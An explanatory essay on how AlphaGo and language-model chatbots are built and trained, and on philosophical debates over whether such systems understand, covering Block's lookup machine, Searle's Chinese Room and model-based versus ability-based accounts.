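# Understanding in Language Models and Game-Playing AI, and What It Means for Trust

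## How AlphaGo and chatbots work, and what they can do

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, about a decade before most experts had expected a machine to do so. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that converse in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and reason. People often talk as if AlphaGo understood Go and chatbots understood the questions they are asked. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems understand anything, and about whether people should rely on them if they don't.

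Much of the disagreement is about what happens inside the machines. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to a target. Programmers do not write the resulting skill by hand, and the weights have no labels explaining what they do, so even the people who built a network may not know what it has learned.

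### The game of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. The empty points directly next to a stone, along the lines, are its liberties. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones. Players usually make a group safe by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once and may not fill either one alone. A group that can secure two eyes is called alive, and one that cannot escape capture is called dead, even while its stones are still on the board. When two neighbouring groups both lack eyes, each side races to fill the other's liberties, and the group with more liberties often wins.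 The ko rule stops the players from recapturing single stones back and forth forever. At the end, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White usually gets 7.5 extra points for moving second.

These short rules allow an enormous number of possible games. A player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. This gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go and 10^123 in chess, too many for any computer to try in either game. Chess programs looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a handwritten formula, but nobody had managed to write a good enough formula for Go.

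### How AlphaGo chooses a move

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) replaced the formula with learning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, some months before the match with Lee.

One of AlphaGo's networks, the policy network, takes in a board position and gives every legal move a probability. The team trained it on 30 million positions from an internet Go server to predict which move a strong human had played next. It was right 57% of the time on positions held back from training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then played games against older versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made the moves that led to wins more probable. This process of improving by trial, error and reward is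 called reinforcement learning. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the day, without looking any moves ahead.

AlphaGo's value network takes in a position and returns a number estimating who will win. When the team first trained it on complete human games, it memorised how those games had ended. Testing on new positions revealed the problem, because the error there (0.37) was about twice the error on the training positions (0.19). Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so memorising the result was easier than learning to judge the board. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and trained the network on those. The two errors became almost equal, at 0.234 on new positions and 0.226 on training positions.

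Tree search joins the two networks. AlphaGo repeats the following steps many times before each move:

1. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree of moves that it has already examined. At each point it follows the move with the largest Q + u. Q is the average result of all earlier walks through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits to it.
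2. When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, the program can add the position there, and the policy network supplies a P for every possible reply.
3. The program scores that position in two ways: with the value network's estimate v, and with the result z of one quick game, which a much faster and cruder move-picker plays out to the end. The score is (1 − λ)v + λz. An even mix, with λ at 0.5, played best.
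4. The score travels back up the path, and every move along it gets an updated Q and one more visit.

Early on, the bonus steers the search towards moves that the policy network rates highly. As visits increase, the bonus shrinks and the search depends mainly on the results. The program then plays the move it has visited most. Go programmers measure the amount of search in visits per move.

AlphaGo's search worked better with the network that imitated humans than with a stronger copy that had improved by playing against itself. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans pick a more varied set of promising moves. So AlphaGo still relied on human habits to choose which moves to consider. Its only objective was to win, and a half-point win counted as much as a large one. The program outputs a move and some estimates of how good it is, but no part of it produces a reason for the move.

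### Learning without human games

AlphaGo's successors did not train on human games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself, starting from random play, and AlphaZero applied the same method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, given only the rules, reached a superhuman level within 24 hours in each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

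The program plays against itself, using search to choose its moves. Training then adjusts the policy network to predict the moves the search chose and the value network to predict the winner. Because search examines positions further ahead than the network alone can, its choices are better training targets than the moves the network would choose without search. The next round of search starts from the improved network, and the cycle repeats.

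The loop can rediscover human knowledge and then go beyond it. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' first-hand stories, David Silver of the AlphaGo team describes AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run. He says the program first discovered the joseki, the corner sequences that human players had refined over many centuries, and later abandoned some of them for its own sequences, which professionals now study.

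KataGo, the open program on which much later research relies, needed far less hardware for this kind of training than AlphaZero, which had used thousands of specialised chips. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo from random play in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, over 4.2 million games. Part of the saving came from training the network to predict more than the winner, including which player would own each point at the end and the winning margin. A win or loss alone gives the network little information about which region of the board it misjudged, while the ownership map shows the region directly. Wu also added some inputs specific to Go, so KataGo has a little more Go knowledge built in than AlphaZero, though it too saw no human games. By the time of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo was the strongest Go program open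 to the public and its newest networks had more than 15,000 processor-days of training behind them, but that paper's specially trained opponents still beat it.

### The match in Seoul

In *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), Lee Sedol admits that he took the match against AlphaGo for a casual experiment and expected an easy opponent. He lost 4–1, winning only the fourth game, according to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), by DeepMind's chief executive.

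AlphaGo's Move 37 in the second game became famous. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn from childhood to play this kind of move on the third or fourth line. According to Silver's account in Dharna and colleagues, some onlookers thought the person placing stones for AlphaGo had made an error. Hassabis (2026) recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

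AlphaGo was doing well in the fourth game until Lee played move 78, a wedge in the centre that commentators called brilliant. Google put this move's chance of being played at 1 in 10,000 too. AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79, when its estimated chance of winning was still about 70%. The estimate collapsed only at move 87. AlphaGo then made a string of bad moves and resigned after move 180.

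The design of the search suggests an unproven explanation for both moves. A move with a tiny P gets a tiny bonus, so the search usually gives it few visits. In the second game, AlphaGo's search visited an improbable move enough times for the results to outweigh its low probability. In the fourth, it probably searched Lee's improbable move too little to be ready for it. For several moves afterwards, the program's estimate of its chance of winning was badly wrong, and nothing in its output indicated the error.

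AlphaGo beat another champion, Ke Jie, in 2017, and *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes human professionals now taking ideas from AlphaGo's games. Lee says the program must be "creative, not just calculative", and Silver calls Move 37 creative. The move was certainly strong, and it went against what human players had taught each other for generations.

### How a chatbot is made

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers that mix in information from the earlier text. The vector for "bat" may at first carry both the animal and the sport meanings, then lose the animal meaning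 if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. A separate rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again. The program repeats these steps hundreds of times to produce a reply of several paragraphs.

Developers build such a model in stages, starting with pretraining. The model works through a vast collection of text, most of it from the internet, and at each point predicts the next token. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so it is much larger when the model nearly ruled out the correct token than when it was merely unsure. Keller and Eisenmann recount the surprising discovery that models trained at large scale on this one task could do many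 others for which nobody had trained them separately.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers next train it on examples of instructions with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that both steps alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the resulting behavior cannot be removed afterwards like a separate filter.

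In the newest stage, developers train the model to reason. They use reinforcement learning again, largely on mathematics and programming, and the model learns to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that these extra tokens improve results on tasks involving logic.

After training, the model's weights stay fixed, so it does not keep learning from its conversations. Along with the model, the product people use includes standing instructions, safety filters, web search, and sometimes notes from earlier chats. When the model produces text in a certain format, the surrounding software treats it as a command, runs a search or a piece of code, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues from there. By repeating these steps, a text predictor can work through a long task and correct itself when a program crashes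 or a search finds nothing.

Lin uses this to assess the common slogan that chatbots are "just autocomplete", which is a fair description of the pretraining objective but a poor one of the finished product. He is equally wary of people who take fluent prose as a sign of beliefs and desires. His distinction also matters in practice, because the same model can fail a task on its own and pass it with a search tool. A claim about what a chatbot can do therefore means little without a description of the setup.

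Language models have a wider range of abilities than any earlier game program. A single model can translate a letter, write software and discuss a poem. Keller and Eisenmann cite gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and language models have since proved new theorems.

### The two kinds of system side by side

| | Go programs | Chatbots |
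|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One game for each trained network | Almost anything people write about, and often images or sound |
| Training signal | Winning or losing, mostly in self-play | The next token, then human ratings, then checkable answers |
| Contact with the world | The board, which is all there is to the game | Mostly other people's text, plus images and tools |
| Output | A move and an estimated chance of winning | Sentences, code, commands to other software |
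| Ease of scoring | Easy: the rules decide who won | Easy for sums and working code, hard for advice or explanation |

AlphaZero mastered three games, but with a separately trained network for each, and a network trained on Go is of no use for chess. The advantage of this narrowness is that every consequence of a move in Go plays out on the board and eventually affects the result from which the network learns. A language model trained only on text has no such direct access to the things the text describes. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a transparent bag. The model's training data includes many descriptions of such bags, but the model has never seen through one. Images help, although they too are records that somebody else chose to make.

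The distinction between game-playing AI and language models is less sharp than it was in 2016. AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search to look for mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Language models can also be trained to reason on problems whose answers a machine can check, which provides a reliable training signal, much as the final score does for KataGo.

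Most answers in conversation, such as a reply to a worried patient or an explanation of why a Go move works, can't be scored by running a program. Training has to rely on human raters' judgments instead, and a rater can approve a wrong answer.

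## What it means to understand something

A rater who scores a chatbot's explanation of a Go move must judge whether the explanation makes sense of the move. People judge each other in a similar way, as when a teacher decides that a pupil understands fractions. Philosophers often start from the commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. On this view, understanding covers many connected things at once and comes in degrees. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine understanding* that accounts of understanding quickly diverge beyond this starting point.

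### Knowledge, competence, intelligence and consciousness

Suppose an adult tells a child that faulty wiring burned down a house. The child now knows why the house burned down but can't explain how faulty wiring starts a fire. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives this as a standard case of knowledge without understanding. Understanding concerns how things depend on one another, whereas a person can know a single fact, such as that it is raining, and know almost nothing else about the weather.

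Some philosophers doubt that this makes understanding different from knowledge. Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that it is a kind of knowledge. If he is right, the child in the example just knows too little. It is also unclear how much a person has to know to understand something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who understands that their eyes are watering because they are chopping onions but has no idea how onions cause this. If understanding always required knowing the mechanism, people would understand very little of everyday life.

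Competence is the ability to do something well. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, and nobody thinks it understands multiplication. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension" and traced the idea to Charles Darwin and to Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) recounts a Victorian critic's objection that Darwin's theory allowed a perfect machine to come about without anybody knowing how to make it. Turing's version was that a machine can compute perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

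Dennett's examples start with bacteria and include rats, which can learn from a single bad experience to avoid a smell. *Comment to Clatterbuck* (Dennett, 2018) argues that they do this without working out what made them ill. They rely mindlessly on the smell, which makes them easy to trick, and have only "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model". Dennett concludes that comprehension is almost always optional, and only partial when it does appear, even in humans. He therefore recommends assuming that an animal lacks human-level comprehension until the evidence indicates otherwise. He also thinks that competence comes first and comprehension can grow out of it. For example, children use words long before they notice that they are doing so. So his slogan leaves open the possibility that a competent machine could come to understand something.

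Understanding is always of something in particular, so a person can be intelligent, in the sense of possessing thought or reason in general, without understanding a given subject. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, uses "intelligent" in this sense and mentions an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. Crusoe reasons as well as anyone else but doesn't understand current politics.

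The feeling of having understood something is a conscious experience, and it is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports findings by the psychologist Frank Keil that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when their idea of it is badly wrong. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, argues that understanding neither requires the feeling nor follows from it. Experience may still help people understand. Many can repeat that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but they seem to grasp it better after seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn.

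### Choosing a system, a target and an account

Chen and colleagues replace the question "Do machines understand?" with a question of the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target. They distinguish four levels at which someone can specify S:

- A base system is a kind of technique, such as language models in general.
- A trained system is one finished product of that technique, such as a particular version of GPT-4.
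- An embedded system is a trained system with access to tools, the internet or a person's prompts.
- A distributed system is the whole group, for example a chatbot and its user, considered as one unit. The unit might understand a logic problem that neither member understands alone.

Lin's point about chatbot setups suggests that a chatbot may understand something with a search tool that it doesn't understand without one. Claims about understanding also need to specify what is understood. "Language" could mean the meanings of words, the grammar of English or what a speaker intends, and a system might do well on one of these and badly on another.

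Anyone who makes a claim about understanding has to say what understanding is. Chen and colleagues sort the proposals into two families. On model-based accounts, a system understands something if it has the right internal representation of it, while on ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what the system can do with the thing, including in new cases. Either kind of account can also require that the representation or ability was caused by the right kind of contact with the thing, or that the system feels something. Chen and colleagues want people who disagree to know whether they disagree about the facts or about the meaning of the word, and they don't defend any one of these options.

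The choice of account determines whether a test result is part of understanding or only evidence of it. On a model-based account, even a perfect exam score is only evidence that the right representation exists, as a high thermometer reading is only evidence of a fever. On an ability-based account, the score comes closer to measuring understanding itself, though most researchers care about a wider ability than answering the questions on the test.

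Evidence of understanding can mislead when something else could have produced it. *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* recalls Clever Hans, a horse in the early twentieth century that seemed to solve arithmetic problems but was reacting to his trainer's involuntary body language. GPT-4's score in the top 10% on the American bar exam raises a related difficulty. Law students who pass usually have relevant experience and can apply what they learned to new cases, but Chen and colleagues observe that a high score may not indicate these things in a language model.

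### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues illustrate the accounts with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of measured distances and returns the entry for that time. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance in metres, t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On the same test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the questions correctly and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION loses marks because its formula ignores air resistance.

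To see the difference, suppose that somebody drops a heavy ball and measures a fall of 75 metres in 4 seconds, and that an answer within 1 metre counts as correct.

- **A stored case, 4 seconds.** LOOK-UP returns 75 metres, which is correct. EQUATION computes 0.5 × 9.8 × 4² = 78.4 metres, which is wrong by 3.4 metres.
- **A new case, 2.5 seconds.** Nobody measured this fall, so LOOK-UP has no answer. EQUATION computes 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5² = 30.6 metres. The air has had less time to slow the ball, which really falls about 30.1 metres, so the answer counts as correct.

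The overall scores therefore depend on the mix of questions. If LOOK-UP's entries are all correct and 83 of 100 questions are about stored times, it scores 83. If ten of those questions are replaced with questions about new times, it scores 73, while EQUATION's score should stay near 76, which would reverse the ranking.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree about the scores but disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark thinks performance on the test is at least part of understanding, so he favours LOOK-UP. Dr Decode treats the scores as indirect evidence of understanding and favours EQUATION because of what is inside it.

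Dr Decode holds a model-based account. EQUATION represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP contains only separate pairs of numbers. Even if the two gave identical answers for every stored time, EQUATION would have the better claim to understanding. It is hard to say which internal properties count and to find them in a system less transparent than a one-line formula. Researchers face this problem when they look in neural networks for a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of a domain and that the system uses to act. Having the representation is also not enough, since a student might have Newton's law of gravitation stored in his brain and misapply it every time, and few teachers would say that he understood it.

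An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION, provided that the relevant ability includes new cases. LOOK-UP fails as soon as the question is about a time outside its table. AlphaGo's value network had a milder version of this fault when it memorised the results of human games. It is harder for this account to decide how wide an ability the test results support. EQUATION's success with heavy balls over short falls doesn't show that it understands falling objects in general, because its prediction for a feather would be absurd. A benchmark score also becomes weaker evidence of any wider ability when developers train a system to do well on that benchmark. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

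The comparison is harder if understanding requires a certain causal history. If LOOK-UP's numbers came from real measurements, the program has a direct link to real falls and even includes the effect of the air, though only for those falls at those times. Chen and colleagues give no history for EQUATION, but the fit between its formula and real falls suggests that measurements shaped it somehow. Two people could reach opposite conclusions because they imagined different histories for the programs.

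This kind of requirement is easier to see when the thing understood is a person. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many conversations. Another Alex, whom the system has never met, is so similar that talking to her would have left it in the same internal state. Many people would still say that the system understands only the Alex it has met. Its model and abilities would fit both women equally well, so only its history with the first Alex can account for the difference. The debate about grounding concerns the same kind of link, between a symbol and the thing in the world it is about.

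Even for humans, philosophers disagree about how much understanding depends on how a person acquired their beliefs. Jonathan Kvanvig describes a dyslexic reader who misreads a history book full of errors and happens to turn every error into a truth. He thinks the reader can still come to understand the history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others reply that nobody can come to understand the world through that kind of luck.

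Requiring experience doesn't help us judge the two programs, since presumably neither feels anything. The requirement is more plausible for understanding things like love or grief. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is probably means that the daughter hasn't felt it, even if she can use the word correctly. But experience might be only the usual way to gain such understanding, and not part of it. Perhaps people can't build a good model of love without having loved, but the understanding consists of the model alone. There is no widely accepted way to measure experience, so this requirement is the hardest to test in a machine.

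### Block's machine

LOOK-UP is easy to expose because its table is short. Block asks what would happen if a table were long enough to have no gaps. He starts from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. People can type only a limited number of different texts in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. In principle, a huge team of programmers could list every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

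The machine stores this list. When the judge types a sentence, it searches for the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out the next line. After the judge's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on for an hour. It would answer sensibly whatever the judge typed. But Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

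Block's subject is intelligence, but his example is also a problem for ability-based accounts of understanding. New cases exposed LOOK-UP's lack of understanding, whereas Block's machine never meets a new case within the hour. A defender of an ability-based account could accept that the machine understands, or add a condition about how it produces its answers, which brings back part of the model-based account. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

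Block compares the machine in his example to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, and he seems to be a genius until somebody notices that the grandmasters are playing each other. The example doesn't imply that every machine merely repeats its makers' thoughts. Block says that if engineers built a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents.

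Nobody could build Block's machine, because its table would be too large. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 1,000^120 = 10^360 possible texts of 120 words, about the number of possible sequences of moves in Go. Most of these texts are nonsense, but an hour-long typed conversation contains far more than 120 words, so the table would still be too large. A real chatbot must therefore produce much of its conversation in some other way. This doesn't prove that it understands, since it could still rely on memorised fragments and shallow rules, but it does rule out the possibility that all its replies come from a table.

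### Woodward, Wilkenfeld, and Mitchell and Krakauer

The philosopher James Woodward connects understanding with the ability to answer the question "What if things had been different?" Someone who understands a system can anticipate which changes in one part would lead to changes elsewhere and which would make no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of car mechanics who can make sense of an engine they have never seen.

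Woodward's question works well on the falling ball. If the fall lasted twice as long, the ball would fall four times as far, because the formula squares the time. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, it would fall 0.5 × 1.6 × 4² = 12.8 metres in 4 seconds, compared with 78.4 metres on Earth. LOOK-UP can't answer this because its table doesn't include gravity. EQUATION can, if someone changes the value of g in its formula. If the question is about thicker air, EQUATION fails too, because its formula doesn't include air. The answers therefore show whether a system has any understanding and where that understanding ends. The questions have to be unexpected, because a system could memorise the answers to familiar ones.

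Daniel Wilkenfeld, another philosopher, proposes that understanding is a form of compression. As Wei explains this view, a person who understands something has a compact representation from which they can recover the relevant information, rather than a long list of separate facts. For example, the single line EQUATION approximately recovers every entry in a 1,000-line table of falls, along with falls that nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues class the proposal as a hybrid because it requires both a certain kind of representation and the ability to use it. "Things fall" is shorter than the formula but recovers almost nothing, so Wei insists that a useful compression must keep enough information to support an explanation.

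In 2023, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell and the complexity scientist David Krakauer offered a more demanding definition. Keller and Eisenmann summarise it as causal knowledge about concepts, where concepts are internal mental models of outside things, of the self, and of how these relate to one another. On this model-based account, a system must represent what causes what, not only what tends to occur together. Including the self makes the definition especially hard for a Go program to meet, because its only input is board positions.

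Some critics doubt that language models, which are trained to predict text, can learn about causes from patterns in text alone. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a system can develop complicated ways of achieving a simple objective. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. This reply rebuts one argument that language models can't have causal models, but it gives no positive evidence that they do. To find such evidence, researchers have to examine the models' internal workings.

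### Truth and degrees

EQUATION's formula is, strictly speaking, false of every ball that falls through air. Scientists often rely on such idealizations, including frictionless planes and perfectly rational buyers, and philosophers disagree about what this implies. Catherine Elgin thinks that understanding doesn't have to be true. She compares an idealization to a paint sample in a hardware store, which can show a customer what a colour is like even if it differs slightly from the real shade. Her opponents hold that only the true parts of an idealization contribute to understanding. Michael Strevens suggests that leaving out a factor can contribute by correctly indicating that the factor makes no difference to the result. On his view, ignoring the air is harmless for the 2.5-second fall, where it changes the answer by half a metre, but not for the 4-second fall, where it changes the answer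 by more than three metres.

The dispute affects how much a mistake counts against the claim that an AI system understands something. For example, AlphaGo was overconfident after its mistake in the fourth game against Lee. If understanding has to be true, the program didn't understand that position, even if it understood others. If understanding can include some falsehood, a critic has to show that the error was serious enough to rule out understanding.

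Many philosophers think that understanding comes in degrees and that this is one of the main ways it differs from knowledge. Wei's example is why the Earth orbits the Sun. A child who mentions the Sun's gravity understands why by classroom standards, but might not by those of a university seminar, and a student who does well in the seminar might not satisfy a panel of astrophysicists. The standard for calling something understanding changes with the audience, while the child's understanding stays the same. *Explicating objectual understanding* proposes three scales for measuring understanding: how well someone can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person is in accepting it. The person must then pass a threshold for us to say outright that they understand a subject.

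The accounts also differ on what makes understanding deeper. On one model-based view, a person who knows Newton's laws understands the planets more deeply than one who knows only Kepler's, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. On an ability-based view, understanding is deeper when it supports good performance in more situations. The two views can lead to different judgments, since someone might know the basic laws but be unable to solve many problems with them.

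Much of the argument about chatbots nevertheless assumes that a system either understands or doesn't. Keller and Eisenmann object to researchers who find one kind of task that people pass and language models fail, then conclude that the models lack the capacity altogether. People also differ in how much of such a capacity they have. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that every system understands at least a little. Block's machine may be an example of a system that performs perfectly but, on a model-based account, doesn't understand at all.

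### Does it understand Go?

The question "Does it understand Go?" depends on what "it" refers to. A chatbot that sends a board position to KataGo and repeats the reply would play superbly, in the same way that Jones plays superbly against grandmasters. The chatbot and KataGo together might understand Go as a distributed system even if the chatbot alone didn't. "Go" needs narrowing too, because choosing strong moves differs from knowing why they work. Philosophers also disagree about whether someone who understands a subject must be able to explain the reasons in words, which AlphaGo can't do.

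In the table, "AlphaGo" means its networks and search combined, and "the chatbot" means a language model without a Go program to help it.

| Account or requirement | Evidence that AlphaGo understands Go | Evidence that a chatbot understands Go |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Internal representations of groups, liberties and eyes that affect which moves it chooses | An internal representation of the current board, built up from a written list of moves, that affects its answers |
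| Ability-based | Strong play in positions unlike those in its training, including strange ones that a good opponent would not create | Legal and sensible moves in new positions, and correct answers about what would change if a stone stood elsewhere |
| Causal history, if required | A reason to think that training on human games and self-play is the right kind of contact with Go | A reason to think that reading about Go is enough contact, or a record of learning from actual play |
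| Experience, if required | A sign that the program feels anything, and an argument that understanding Go depends on it | The same, from something other than its own reports, which could echo what people have written about their feelings |

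## Can a system that only processes symbols understand?

A computer only combines symbols by rules. In AlphaGo the symbols stand for stones on a board, and in a chatbot they stand for pieces of words. The philosopher John Searle argued that such processing can never be enough for understanding, however good the results. His argument goes further than Block's because it applies to every possible program, not only to one that looks up stored replies.

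### Searle's room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers aren't told whether he ate it, but most will say he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a general description of what happens in restaurants. Searle uses "strong AI" for the view that such a program literally understands the story. He does not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

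Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He can't read Chinese, and people outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone. He doesn't know that the batches are a script, a story and a list of questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to the people outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

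The argument runs as follows:

1. A computer program consists of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape.
2. The man in the room follows such a program, and he does everything that a computer does when it runs one.
3. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
4. If running the program doesn't give the man an understanding of Chinese, it can't give one to anything else.
5. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

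Searle later gave a shorter version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists as his "derivation from axioms". Its central axiom is that syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, isn't enough for semantics, what the symbols mean.

Searle accepts that machines can think. He regards the brain as one, and he accepts that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too, though it might use a different chemistry. He denies only that a program is enough for thought. In his view, the brain's biology produces intentionality, the property of being about something, much as a plant's biology carries out photosynthesis. In a 1999 review for The New York Review of Books, he wrote that nobody expects a perfect computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza.

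The journalist Robert Wright thinks step 1 describes the AI of 1980, not today's. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, he points out that the man's rule book converts one string of meaningless shapes directly into another. A language model instead builds an internal map during training, on which words with similar meanings lie close together, and uses that map to produce its replies.

Searle's 1999 review already contains an answer to Wright's objection. An ordinary symbol-manipulating machine can do any calculation that a neural network can, so the man could in principle run a language model with pencil and paper. If the model had a trillion weights and used each of them once per token, and he did one multiplication a second, each token would take him about 32,000 years. Wright's objection therefore doesn't refute step 1, but it makes step 4 harder to accept, because the man's calculations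 would contain a map of word meanings that he knows nothing about.

### The man and the system

The most common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. In Chen and colleagues' terms, he belongs to a distributed system. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does every calculation in his head and works outdoors. The man would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand it either.

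This doesn't quite follow, because a man might contain a process with abilities he lacks. The computer scientist John McCarthy makes this point in a note archived on SAILDART (1990). He compares the case to one body with two personalities. Man1 is the man's usual personality, which doesn't know Chinese, and Man2 is the Chinese-knowing personality of the process Man1 carries out by following the rules. A similar point applies to the original room, where the man is only one part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the philosopher David Cole's fantasy of a brain whose neurons are conscious. If the neurons thought only in Chinese, together they could still produce a person who understood only English.

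Searle had considered the idea of two subsystems in one man. He says they aren't remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers and the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding, he says, is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that his stomach also takes in inputs and produces outputs, and somebody could describe it as running a program, so by that standard it would understand things too.

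The stomach is a poor comparison because it can't answer questions. An ability-based account of understanding that requires sensible answers to a wide range of new questions would exclude stomachs and include the Chinese subsystem. Searle is right that his opponents assume good answers indicate understanding, but he makes his own assumption, that if anything in the man understood Chinese, the man would know. His example shows that a person can carry out a program without understanding what it is about, but it leaves open whether the process itself understands anything.

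In another reply, critics ask how anyone knows that other people understand Chinese. We judge them by their behaviour, so it seems unfair to deny that a computer understands if it behaves equally well. Searle says the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out. He agrees that we would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, until we learned that a man inside was shuffling symbols he couldn't read. We credit dogs and apes with minds partly because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise, and partly because they are made of the same kind of stuff as we are.

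Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, follows Turing in thinking that whether people take a system to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is", because the social and moral consequences depend on how people regard the system. He also distinguishes casual users, who in effect pass a chatbot when they accept its answer, from experts, who may fail the same system after probing it for weaknesses. Turing himself compared his test to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". So even for a critic who agrees with Searle that behaviour isn't understanding, some behaviour is much better evidence of understanding than the rest.

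The conviction that the man doesn't understand may also arise because no meaning comes to his mind when he looks at the Chinese symbols. In 2010 Searle described his argument as being about consciousness as well as intentionality, a shift that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 1980 argument doesn't directly support. The 1980 paper does mention consciousness, contrary to what Wright says, in a remark about artificial brains, but none of the steps above depends on it. Someone could add the premise that understanding requires a conscious experience of understanding. But testing a machine for experience is difficult, and the premise is contestable, because a robot might be as conscious as a dog and understand no language, and perhaps a program could understand language without being conscious.

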